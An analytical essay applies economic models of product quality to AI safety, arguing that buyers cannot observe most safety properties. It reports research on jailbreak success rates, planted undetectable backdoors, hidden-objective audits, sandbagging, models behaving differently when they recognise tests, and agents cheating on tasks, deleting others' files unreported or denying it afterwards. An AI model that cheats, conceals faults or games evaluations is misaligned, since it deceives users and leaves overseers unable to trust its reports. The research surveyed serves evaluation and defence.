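# AI safety as a quality that buyers cannot observe: what happens to models of quality competition

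## Models of quality competition and the assumption that buyers see quality

Vertical differentiation is competition between versions of a product that all buyers rank in the same order, though they differ in how much they will pay for the better one. Tirole (1988), in *The Theory of Industrial Organization*, gives the Volvo and the Hyundai as an example. Most people would take the Volvo if the prices were equal, but more of them may still buy the Hyundai. Since the 1970s economists have used such models to work out how much quality firms supply, and how this changes when one firm has the market to itself.

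Models of quality competition seem to apply naturally to AI safety. Other things equal, a buyer would rather have an AI model that behaves as its developer and users intend (alignment) and continues to do so under attack or in unfamiliar conditions (robustness). Economists have long asked whether a carmaker with market power would supply more or less safety than one facing competition, and the same question can be asked about AI developers. The standard economic models give a rather qualified answer. They also all assume that buyers know the product's characteristics before they purchase, as Tirole states at the start of the chapter on quality. If a buyer cannot tell a safe AI model from an unsafe one, the answer may not apply.

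### What the standard models predict

The monopoly case goes back to Michael Spence in 1975 and Eytan Sheshinski in 1976. Suppose a firm sells a single version of a product, and buyers take D(p, q) units at price p and quality q. If the firm adds a little quality, it can raise its price without losing customers. The size of the increase depends on how much the marginal buyer, who was only just willing to buy, values the added quality, since keener buyers would stay anyway. A planner maximizing total benefit would consider the average buyer instead. For a given number of units sold, the monopolist therefore supplies too little quality when the marginal buyer values it less than the average buyer does, and too much when the marginal buyer values it more. Tirole illustrates the second case with a concert hall that hands out booklets explaining the music. The keenest concertgoers need the booklets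 least, but the hall is trying to attract people who are unsure about coming, so it provides too many.

The qualification "for a given number of units sold" matters, as one of Tirole's exercises shows. Buyers' taste for quality, θ, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A buyer gains θq − p from a purchase, and a unit of quality q costs q²/2 to make. The monopolist chooses quality 2/3 and serves a third of the buyers. The planner also chooses quality 2/3 but serves two thirds of them. If sales were held at the monopolist's one third, however, the planner would choose quality 5/6. So the monopolist undersupplies quality if the alternative is a rule about quality alone, but gets it exactly right if the alternative is a planner who sets both quality and sales.

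*Quality and Imperfect Competition* (Gaudin, 2022) extends the analysis to several firms, where the marginal buyer may be choosing between two sellers or deciding whether to buy at all. When all buyers put the same value on extra quality, a monopolist supplies the right quality for its output, but an oligopoly may supply too little, even though buyers can see quality. This happens when the customers a firm wins by cutting its price are more likely to come from rivals than those it wins by improving its product.

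Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, model a monopolist that sells a product line. The firm knows how tastes vary across the market but cannot tell one buyer from another, so it posts a schedule of prices P(q) and lets buyers choose. A decent cheap version would tempt people who would otherwise pay for the best one, so the firm makes its cheap versions worse than competitive firms would and can then charge more at the top. The buyer with the strongest taste for quality gets the same quality as under competition, everyone else gets less, the range of qualities extends lower, and some buyers drop out. In one example, tastes are spread evenly up to a maximum, θmax, and one more unit of quality costs a + bq. A buyer with taste θ then gets (θ − a)/b under competition and (2θ − θmax − a)/b from the monopolist. If tastes run from 0 to 10, with a = 0 and b = 1, the buyer at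 10 gets quality 10 either way, but under monopoly the buyer at 8 gets 6 instead of 8 and everyone below 5 buys nothing. The result at the top is somewhat fragile, since de Meza (1997), in *Product diversity under monopoly*, showed that a mild change in the assumption about preferences lets a monopolist offer better top versions than a competitive industry would.

*Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) is the classic treatment of quality competition between rival firms. Firms decide whether to enter, then choose their quality, then set prices after seeing one another's qualities. Buyers share the same tastes but differ in income, which is uniformly distributed from a to b, with b between 2a and 4a. Production costs nothing at any quality. If two firms choose the same quality, they undercut each other until the price reaches zero. So one chooses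 the highest feasible quality, the other chooses a lower one, and both make a profit. With three or more firms in the market, none makes a profit, so a third firm facing even a small entry cost stays out.

Quality costs nothing in this model, so the lower-quality firm chooses to be worse only to avoid a price war. The model's revenue formulas show how strong that motive is. In an example with incomes between 1 and 3, quality is a multiplier on the income a buyer has left after paying, and going without the product has a multiplier of 1. A firm with quality 2 then earns 0.69, and a rival with quality 1.5 earns 0.04. If the rival raises its quality to 1.8, those revenues fall to 0.28 and 0.01.

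### A numerical example

Suppose a firm can supply two versions of a product. The basic version costs 10 to supply and is worth 15 to a buyer. The safe version costs 14 and is worth 25. All buyers are alike, each buys at most one unit, and each knows which version the firm is selling.

A monopolist charges what buyers will pay, so it earns 25 − 14 = 11 on the safe version and 15 − 10 = 5 on the basic one, and it supplies the safe one. Under competition, prices fall to cost and these gains go to the buyer, who picks the safe version at a price of 14. Market structure in this example therefore affects who keeps the 11 but not the level of safety. Orosel and Zauner (2004), in *Vertical Product Differentiation When Quality Is Unobservable to Buyers*, use the same benchmark before they make quality unobservable. With visible quality, enough firms and no cost of entry, the price of each quality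 equals its cost, and every buyer gets the quality he or she likes best at those prices.

That result depends on buyers being alike, because the marginal buyer and the average buyer are then the same. Suppose instead that, out of 100 buyers, 40 value the two versions as before and the other 60 value the safe version at only 17. A monopolist that can sell only one version earns 500 by selling the basic one to everybody at 15, 440 by selling the safe one to the 40 at 25, or 300 by selling the safe one to everybody at 17, so it chooses the basic version. Yet supplying the safe version to everybody would create 620 of value over cost, against 500 for the basic one. The average buyer would pay 5.2 extra for safety, more than the 4 it costs, but the marginal buyer would pay only 2, and this gap produces Spence's distortion. If the firm can sell both versions, it earns 740 by selling the safe one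 to the 40 and the basic one to the 60, which in this example is also the best outcome overall.

### Where the models rely on buyers' sight

In these models, buyers know exactly what quality they are getting, and only sellers or regulators lack information. Spence traced the monopoly distortion to prices that do not reflect how much the keener buyers value quality, which leaves a regulator guessing at the average valuation. Mussa and Rosen's monopolist cannot tell which customers value quality more.

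The mathematics depends on this at one point. Profit is (p − c(q)) · D(p, q), where c(q) is the cost of a unit and q is the quality the product really has. A small improvement adds c′(q) to the cost of every unit sold. It also raises demand, by an amount D_q, so the firm can sell more units or charge more for them at once. The firm stops improving its product where the two effects balance:

(p − c(q)) · D_q = c′(q) · D.

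Kwiatkowski (2025), in *Can Price Inform Quality when Verification is Costly?*, puts the condition briefly: price will reflect quality if consumers know that quality.

Sibly (2003), in *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency*, calls the Spence and Sheshinski analysis a full information model and points out that it starts from a demand curve that already includes quality. Sibly distinguishes the quality that buyers perceive from technical quality, the kind an engineer would measure. A fixed function links the two, so buyers may have their own scale for quality but are not misled about it, and the firm can raise perceived quality only by raising technical quality.

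Mussa and Rosen's price schedule P(q) also works only if buyers can observe quality q, because buyers choose a point on the schedule. Otherwise the firm could sell the cheapest version under every label, including "premium".

In Shaked and Sutton's model, firms see their rivals' qualities before setting prices, and the income level that divides one firm's buyers from another's depends on the actual qualities. In Gaudin's basic model, firms choose quality and price without seeing their rivals' choices. Firms in that model can settle on definite prices and qualities in equilibrium because the products also differ in features on which buyers' tastes vary. If the products differed only in quality, no such equilibrium would exist. In both models, buyers respond to true quality.

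Now suppose demand depends on the quality buyers believe they are getting, qᵉ, so that it is D(p, qᵉ). If the firm changes the true q without buyers noticing, their beliefs and demand stay the same, and the term with D_q vanishes. The effect of a small improvement on profit is then just its cost, −c′(q) · D, which is negative at every level of quality. This is true even though buyers want safety as much as before and it costs the same to provide. Barigozzi and Ma (2018) trace a duopolist's choice of quality to two effects, one they name after Spence and one that works through the rival's price. Both require someone outside the firm to notice the change in quality.

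In the running example, a monopolist whose buyers believe the product is safe faces these profits per unit:

| Version the firm supplies | Buyers see the version | Buyers believe it is safe and pay 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 25 − 14 = 11 | 25 − 14 = 11 |
| Basic | 15 − 10 = 5 | 25 − 10 = 15 |

At the competitive price of 14, the same substitution raises the firm's profit from 0 to 4 a unit. The firm gains 4 a unit at any price, because safety costs 4 a unit. Buyers who work this out will expect the basic version and refuse to pay more than 15.

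The standard models leave three predictions to test against hidden quality.

1. Firms recover the cost of quality from buyers. In the example an extra 4 of cost brings in up to 10 of extra price. If buyers cannot see the version, they pay the same whether or not the firm has spent the 4.
2. A monopolist's distortion depends on which buyers it serves, because it matches quality to the tastes of the marginal one. If quality is hidden, the marginal buyer reacts to what the firm says about the product and not to what it does to it.
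3. Rival firms separate into high and low tiers to escape a price war. If quality is hidden, two firms can differ in price and reputation while selling much the same thing.

### Search, experience and credence quality

Economists sort quality by when a buyer learns it. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search goods, whose quality a buyer can judge before purchase, from experience goods, whose quality a buyer learns only by using them. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality a buyer may not be able to judge even after use. Tirole's examples of the three are a dress, the taste of canned food, and the amount of fluoride in a toothpaste. Most products mix the three. In Orosel and Zauner's examples, a shopper sees at once that a fruit is rotten, a driver learns a car's mileage after a short time and its durability after a long one, and nobody learns for certain from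 driving a car how likely it was to break down. Safety is close to that last case, because a buyer who has had no accident has learned very little about a small probability of one.

Models of search goods need to explain which products firms choose to offer, and the standard results apply. Models of experience goods need to explain how buyers learn about quality and whether the prospect of repeat purchases keeps sellers honest. The informational issue arises "with a vengeance" for credence goods, in Tirole's phrase, because repeat purchases can't discipline sellers if buyers never find out the quality of what they bought.

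AI models have properties of all three kinds, and how far anyone can check the safety-related ones is a large question. Economists who model the AI market have tended to start with experience quality. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) simulates a market of good and bad AI systems in which buyers often cannot tell whether a system is broadly reliable before they commit to it. They find out afterwards, but the market is so large that they learn almost nothing from one bad purchase about the next. With credence quality, buyers do not find out even after they commit.

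Orosel and Zauner call their product an experience good, but their definition includes goods whose quality customers cannot learn through use and only an agency's tests can reveal. Under Darby and Karni's classification, those are credence goods.

"Credence" also has two uses. In one, the seller hides the quality of the thing sold, as with the toothpaste. In the other, buyers do not know what they need and rely on the seller to tell them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, describe this second kind of market, with doctors, mechanics and taxi drivers in strange cities as examples. Customers can tell afterwards how well off they are, but they cannot judge whether they got the treatment they needed, and sometimes they cannot even tell which treatment they got.

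*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) gives the example of a car with a leaking cooler. A mechanic may replace only the gasket when the car needs a new cooler, so that it soon leaks again (undertreatment). The mechanic may also fit a new cooler when a gasket would have been enough (overtreatment), or fit a gasket and bill for a cooler (overcharging). According to Dulleck and colleagues, a buyer's valuation of a credence good stays constant once the quality is sufficient, while the valuation of an experience good keeps rising with quality. The results for mechanics therefore do not transfer automatically to vertical differentiation, where every buyer prefers the better version.

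The safety of an AI model is mostly a hidden quality, meaning that more of it is better but the buyer cannot see how much there is. A developer that advises a hospital on how much testing and monitoring its chatbot needs is also in the position of a mechanic, who both recommends repairs and sells them.

### Seen, detectable, verifiable

Quality that buyers cannot see may still be detectable by an expert or verifiable in court. Buyers cannot detect fluoride, for example, but a chemist can measure it and a judge can read the chemist's report. Experts can also measure pesticide residue on vegetables, but agencies test only a few products in any period. Orosel and Zauner therefore assume that a firm selling lower quality than it announced runs some chance each period that the public will find out. They also assume that contracts cannot depend on quality, so buyers can rely only on expert detection.

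Quality that can be detected cannot always be verified. Pflum, writing about the regulation of service quality, contrasts health care with telephone networks and public water, where a regulator can count dropped calls or measure a contaminant in parts per million. In health care, quality may depend on the technique or intensity of treatment, which is hard to define or measure even if the regulator can observe it. The conditions also do not follow a fixed order. A hotel guest notices a surly receptionist immediately, but no court could enforce a clause about friendliness.

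Each condition gives a firm a different reason to supply quality. If buyers can see quality themselves, raising it increases demand immediately, which is the D_q term. If experts can detect it, a dishonest firm risks losing future sales. If a court can verify it, contracts, damages and warranties become possible. Tirole counts goods under full warranty as search goods in a broad sense, because a buyer whom the producer will fully compensate has no reason to worry about quality beforehand. This argument requires that someone can establish afterwards how well the product performed and attribute any failure to the producer alone. Often the buyer's own handling contributed to the failure, and a buyer with full cover has little reason to be careful.

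In the literature on mechanics and doctors, "verifiable" has a narrower sense, meaning that customers can confirm which treatment the seller provided, even if they don't know whether they needed it. "Liability" means that the seller has to provide a treatment sufficient to solve the problem. Dulleck and colleagues use both terms this way when they compare the two rules.

### Harm to third parties

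A firm may also neglect safety because the people who benefit from it are not its customers. If the extra 10 of value from the safe version in the running example goes entirely to bystanders, a fully informed buyer values either version at 15. The monopolist then sells the basic version, which earns it 5 rather than 1, although the safe version would create a total surplus of 11 rather than 5. It supplies the safe version only when the buyer receives more than two fifths of the 10, enough to cover the extra cost of 4. The threshold is the same under competition, because a buyer who faces prices equal to cost also weighs this share of the benefit against the extra 4.

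We can tell this problem from hidden quality by imagining that the buyer knows everything about the product. If the firm then supplies the safe version, the cause was missing information, and tests, labels or a reputation might fix it. If the firm still supplies the basic version, disclosure to buyers will not help, and the remedy has to make somebody pay for the harm, through liability, a tax or a rule.

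The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that people use to make intimate images of others without their consent. The harm falls on the victims and is not part of the cost of developing the product. The report adds that private firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Untraceable harms connect the problem of harm to third parties with that of hidden quality, because customers cannot use them to judge a product and courts cannot use them to hold a developer liable. The report also describes developers who risk losing market share to less cautious rivals if they delay a release for more testing. Hidden quality would make this worse, because customers notice a late release but not the testing that caused it.

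*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the AI industry without relying on buyers to see quality. A single provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that offer their customers a chatbot. The agencies' sales do not depend directly on how safe the chatbot is. But when it gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money through damage to its reputation or a penalty, so safety training lowers an agency's costs much as a more efficient machine would. Under these assumptions, competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider bears no accident costs in the basic version of the paper's model, and it may invest too little because the fees it negotiates do not give it the full benefit of its work.

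This model makes safety profitable by assuming that accidents come to light and that their cost falls on a firm that can do something about them. Tsoy analyzes only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks. The assumptions are reasonable for everyday chatbot errors, but much less so for faults that stay hidden for years or whose victims never learn which model was involved.

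## How far the safety of an AI model can be checked

In Tsoy's model, travel agencies pay for a safer chatbot because its mistakes cause them penalties or lost reputation. Other safety failures may never cause anyone such losses, and how often they do depends on who can find the failures. Orosel and Zauner's model includes a detection probability, φ, which is the chance in each period that the public catches a dishonest firm. A single value of φ is not enough for AI models, because "safety" covers several properties, and a person who can easily check one may have no way to check another.

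Six properties cover most of what people mean by AI safety. Factual reliability is how often a model's answers are true. Refusal of harmful requests means declining to help with, say, a chemical weapon. Resistance to jailbreaks means still declining when someone words the request to get around the model's training. Honest conduct on tasks matters for agents, which are models that carry out long jobs with software tools. An honest agent does the work it reports having done and keeps to the rules its user set. Hidden goals are aims that a model pursues without showing them, whether a person put them there or training produced them by accident. Rare catastrophic behaviour is a very harmful act in circumstances that hardly ever arise.

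| Property | Who can check it | When | What it takes | Kind of quality for an ordinary buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual reliability | A buyer who knows some of the answers | Before purchase and during use | Staff time to mark a sample | Experience; credence if the buyer cannot judge the answers |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Anyone with an account; specialists for weapons | Before purchase | A list of requests | Search |
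| Resistance to jailbreaks | Skilled attackers | Before release, and again after each new attack | Minutes to many hours of expert time per model | Credence |
| Honest conduct on tasks | Someone who reads the full record of the work | After each task | A close audit of many runs | Partly experience, mostly credence |
| Hidden goals | Researchers with access to the model's internals and training data | Before release, if the developer lets them in | Days or weeks of specialist work | Credence |
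| Rare catastrophic behaviour | Nobody directly | Often only after an accident | Millions of trials, or indirect argument | Credence |

A law firm can check factual reliability by asking several models a few hundred questions with known answers and counting the errors, but even then the result depends on what it counts. In April 2025 OpenAI published hallucination (false answer) rates for its models o1 and o3 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The newer o3 answered 59% of the questions correctly, against 47% for o1, but it also gave false answers to 33%, against 16%, because it attempted more questions. A firm that looked only at correct answers would have chosen o3, while a firm whose staff act on whatever the model writes might have been better off with o1. Both models are out of date, but anyone comparing newer ones still has to choose which answers to count.

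It is easy to check whether a model refuses a single request, but harder to summarize its refusals overall. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document Anthropic published with the model, compares it with Claude Opus 5. The newer model did better in long conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic also tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Of the models compared, it helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often. A security company trying out the model would notice the helpfulness within a day but might never discover that it refuses fewer malicious requests than the others. The company would also have little reason to check, since it is usually not the victim of such requests.

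### Rare failures

Suppose a tester runs a model n times, under the conditions in which people will use it, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The upper limit on p therefore satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

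A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can rule out failure rates above 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the tester needs about 4.7 million trials to rule out the same rate.

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that may fail no more than about once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Testing could not establish such a rate even with a great many copies running at once. They also rejected the idea of having several teams write the program separately and then multiplying the failure rates. Multiplying is valid only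 if the programs fail independently, and nobody can show that they do without the testing this method was meant to avoid.

The same objection applies to AI developers, who often combine several defences. Suppose a model's training, a filter on incoming requests and a monitor on outgoing answers each miss one harmful request in 1,000. Together they miss one in a billion only if a request that gets past one defence is no more likely than other harmful requests to get past the rest. A cleverly disguised request that gets past one is probably more likely to get past the others too, which would make the combined miss rate higher.

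Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, then sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it roughly even odds of running for another t hours without failing. A month of testing without failures is therefore weak evidence about how the program will perform over the next ten years.

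AI testers have an advantage over test pilots because they can run thousands of copies of a model in parallel. Asking three million short questions is manageable, but three million runs of an agent that works for hours are much harder, especially because a person or a program has to judge whether each run went wrong. The trials also have to resemble real use, which keeps changing as people find new uses for the models.

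Wide use can reveal rare faults to a model's developer. A model that answers a billion requests a day and fails once in a million fails about a thousand times a day, and a developer that monitors its traffic has a good chance of noticing. A customer who makes 50 requests a day would wait about 55 years on average for one failure. The developer can therefore learn about such faults when the buyer cannot, as economic models of hidden quality assume.

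Developers can also extrapolate from a limited set of tests to real use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test question is to bring out a bad answer, look at how that likelihood rises among the worst few questions, and project the trend to the much larger number of questions in real use. This works provided that the worst questions in use are of the same sort as the worst ones in the test.

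### Attacks that nobody has tried

The 3/n rule assumes that inputs are drawn at random, but an attacker chooses them. A million ordinary conversations without a harmful answer therefore provide almost no evidence of how the model responds when someone is trying to get a harmful answer.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers models released up to October 2025. It says the institute's experts found at least one "universal" jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. However, the effort required increased between two tests on biological misuse, which used models released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to break the safeguards of the first model and more than 7 hours for the second.

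Testing laboratories rate safes in much the same way, by how many minutes a skilled burglar with ordinary tools needs to get in. The rating stays fairly accurate because burglars have to do the drilling each time, whereas a jailbreak is text that anyone can copy. AISI's experts needed only 10 minutes for the earlier model because the weakness was already public, but they had to invent a new attack for the later one. If somebody published that attack, the 7 hours would probably shrink to minutes too, unless the developer had blocked it by then.

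Test results for one system or subject are also a poor guide to others. Some recent systems failed against basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others resisted jailbreaking for many hours. Systems that resisted requests about biological weapons were often much weaker on other subjects. Open-weight models are especially hard to protect because users can download them, cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any added monitor.

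AISI found almost no link between a model's capability, which buyers can see, and its robustness. Differences in general capability accounted for about a tenth of the differences in resistance to attack. The institute attributes differences in robustness mainly to how much effort and money went into the defences. In the running example, spending an extra 4 per unit does make the model safer, but buyers cannot infer from the model's capability whether the firm spent it.

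Newer figures come from Gray Swan, a security company that tests models and runs public contests in breaking them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the chance that an attempted jailbreak gets help with chemical weapons as 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures are 2.9% and 6.2%. In a public contest with 24 models in November 2026, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant.

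Even at these low rates, an attacker who tried 1,000 times against the most resistant model would get through at least once with a probability of about 95% (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), if the attempts were independent.

Attempts are far from independent, though, because success depends so much on the attacker. Gray Swan counts 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, an average of more than 1,200 attempts each. Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and those who did averaged 133 breaks. If a bank has its own staff spend an afternoon attacking a model before buying it, the results will mostly reflect how skilled the staff are at attacking models.

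### Faults that someone has hidden

Some faults may be impossible to find even with full access. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a hypothetical company that pays a contractor to train a classifier, such as one that decides on loans. The classifier performs as ordered, but the contractor keeps a secret key and can use it to reverse any decision with a tiny change to the application. Security researchers use the term "backdoor" for a fault like this, which stays dormant until a particular input arrives.

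One of their proofs concerns an inspector who can only send inputs and look at outputs. The contractor adds a check for a digital signature, which software companies use to show that an update is genuine, and the classifier misbehaves only when the input carries a valid one. To find an input on which the tampered classifier differs from a clean one, the inspector would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe nobody can do in a reasonable time. This method works for any model, but someone reading the code could spot the added check.

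In another proof, the inspector has the whole network and all the training data. The proof covers a family of simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never alters. The contractor draws those numbers from a distribution subtly different from the one specified. Telling the two distributions apart would mean solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable, so no efficient test can distinguish the sabotaged network from a normal one. No efficient method can therefore certify such a network as robust to small changes in its input, because a sabotaged network would pass too.

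The theorem means that no auditor can promise to find every planted fault in every model. Its result for full access concerns small, rather artificial networks and does not apply directly to large language models. It also requires a skilled saboteur, so it gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces undetectable goals by accident, or that such goals would be especially well hidden. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in 2024 that in some settings an owner can remove a backdoor without ever finding out whether there was one.

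To measure how often auditors succeed, researchers usually hide a fault in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model at Anthropic to do whatever it had learned would earn a reward from the automated scorers used in training, even if the user didn't want it, and to conceal this aim. Of the four teams that investigated, the three with access to the model's internals and training data found the hidden aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

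Three successes out of four is weak evidence about the success rate, since it is compatible with any rate from about 19% to 99%. The difference between the teams is more informative, but it is only suggestive because just one team failed. An ordinary customer has the same access as that team.

Other experiments of this kind have given very different rates. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent audit the same model. A single investigation found the hidden aim 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, did far better with models trained to misbehave on a particular cue. A simple statistical test on the models' internal activity ranked a case of imminent misbehaviour above a normal case more than 99% of the time.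 The researchers cautioned that a fault planted in this way may be easier to detect than a goal that arises naturally.

Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, has been harder to catch. In December 2025, AISI published an auditing game that tested ten detection methods. One group prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another group could not reliably tell which ones did. The most dependable method was to retrain each model briefly on a correct example of the task. This brought out the concealed ability, but it also improved some models that were not sandbagging, causing false alarms.

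Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden goal, and an audit catches 75% of these and raises a false alarm on 10% of the harmless ones. For a buyer, a clean result then lowers the chance of a hidden goal from 1% to about 0.3%. If the audit catches only 13%, a clean result lowers it only to 0.97%. Even with the better audit, about 93% of the alarms would be false. Unlike auditors of a commercial model, auditors in an experiment also have good reason to suspect that there is something to find.

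Few outsiders get the access that the successful teams had. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside evaluations often took place on the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo, which carries out such evaluations itself, wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. In November 2026, the research organization Transluce agreed to try something similar by spending six weeks on site at OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will review the company's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. The value of such audits depends as much on who pays for them and who can understand the results as it does on access.

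### Tests that a model recognizes

Every test of a model's conduct relies on the model behaving in the test as it would in use. This is less certain if the model can recognize that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and models have become better at this. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by AISI in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so its output was an unreliable guide to whether it had recognized a test.

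For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, a judge found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

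It is hard to guess whether a model will behave better or worse in safety tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Correctly stating the test's purpose improved the results substantially, and misstating it made them substantially worse.

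peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a shift toward better conduct under observation. In one test environment that tempts agents to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The previous version barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

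The two findings may be compatible, because peralice's added line both announced a test and hinted at what it measured, which is the information that mattered in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment. The bias is hard for buyers to correct because it can go in either direction. If every model behaved 10 points better in tests than in use, buyers could subtract 10 points. But if some models behave better in tests, some behave worse, and the gap varies with what the test seems to be about, published scores may not even rank the models in the right order.

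Developers share some of this uncertainty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes. Although Anthropic has complete access to its own models, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity testing.

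OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring in use at least partly avoids the problem of artificial tests, but only the developer or the customer who owns the data can do it.

### Cheating, and how closely someone looks

Honesty in carrying out tasks has become one of the better-measured properties of AI models. Gray Swan's tracker includes a test in which agents can cheat while doing ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

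Cheating rates differ widely between models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a buyer could learn something from the maker's name, but it is an uncertain guide because Google has models at both 8.0% and 62.8%. Fable 5.2's low rate also calls for caution, because its cheating fell sharply in peralice's experiment when the instructions described a benchmark.

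Measured cheating rates depend heavily on how closely someone reads the logs. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 runs one by one, covering 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had reported cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. Those audits used other models, and the 0.3% is a share of all logs, not just successful ones, so closer reading does not explain all of this large gap. An explicit ban on cheating, with warnings about the consequences, lowered the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still had some successes that relied on cheating.

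Safety faults that buyers cannot see can inflate the capability they think they can see. In the same audit, the average model passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, and the pass rates of some individual models were up to five times too high. A customer who compared models by their pass rates would have been comparing a mixture of capability and dishonesty.

Asking the model is the easiest check, but it doesn't work very well. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models AISI tested on cyber tasks cheated, and most would not admit it afterwards. AISI treats its count of cheating as a lower bound because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

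### Whether customers can tell

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that most customers will be no better at evaluating a complex machine learning model than airline passengers are at evaluating aviation software. Customers who cannot tell how risky a system is cannot offer less for a riskier one, or put pressure on a developer that neglects safety. They could wait for accidents and learn from those, but this exposes everyone to harm in the meantime and does not help if the first accident is irreversible. Askell and colleagues added that the developers themselves might find safety very hard to measure, because nobody can try every possible input and the reasons for a network's decisions are obscure.

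Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is more optimistic about everyday failures. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, points out that safety and product quality are often hard to separate. Chatbots that invent company policies cost their owners money and embarrass them. This unreliability keeps AI out of high-stakes work such as core financial services, so a developer that eliminated it would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Competition should therefore lead developers to invest considerably in preventing accidents that are fairly frequent and that impose losses on customers or slow adoption. Trout does not expect competition to have this effect on catastrophic risks, which are too rare and uncertain for reducing them to win customers.

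As evidence that firms neglect those risks, Trout cites press accounts of hurried safety evaluations and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted more priority for safety research. This is suggestive, but the experts surveyed could want more safety work even if firms were already doing as much as customers would pay for.

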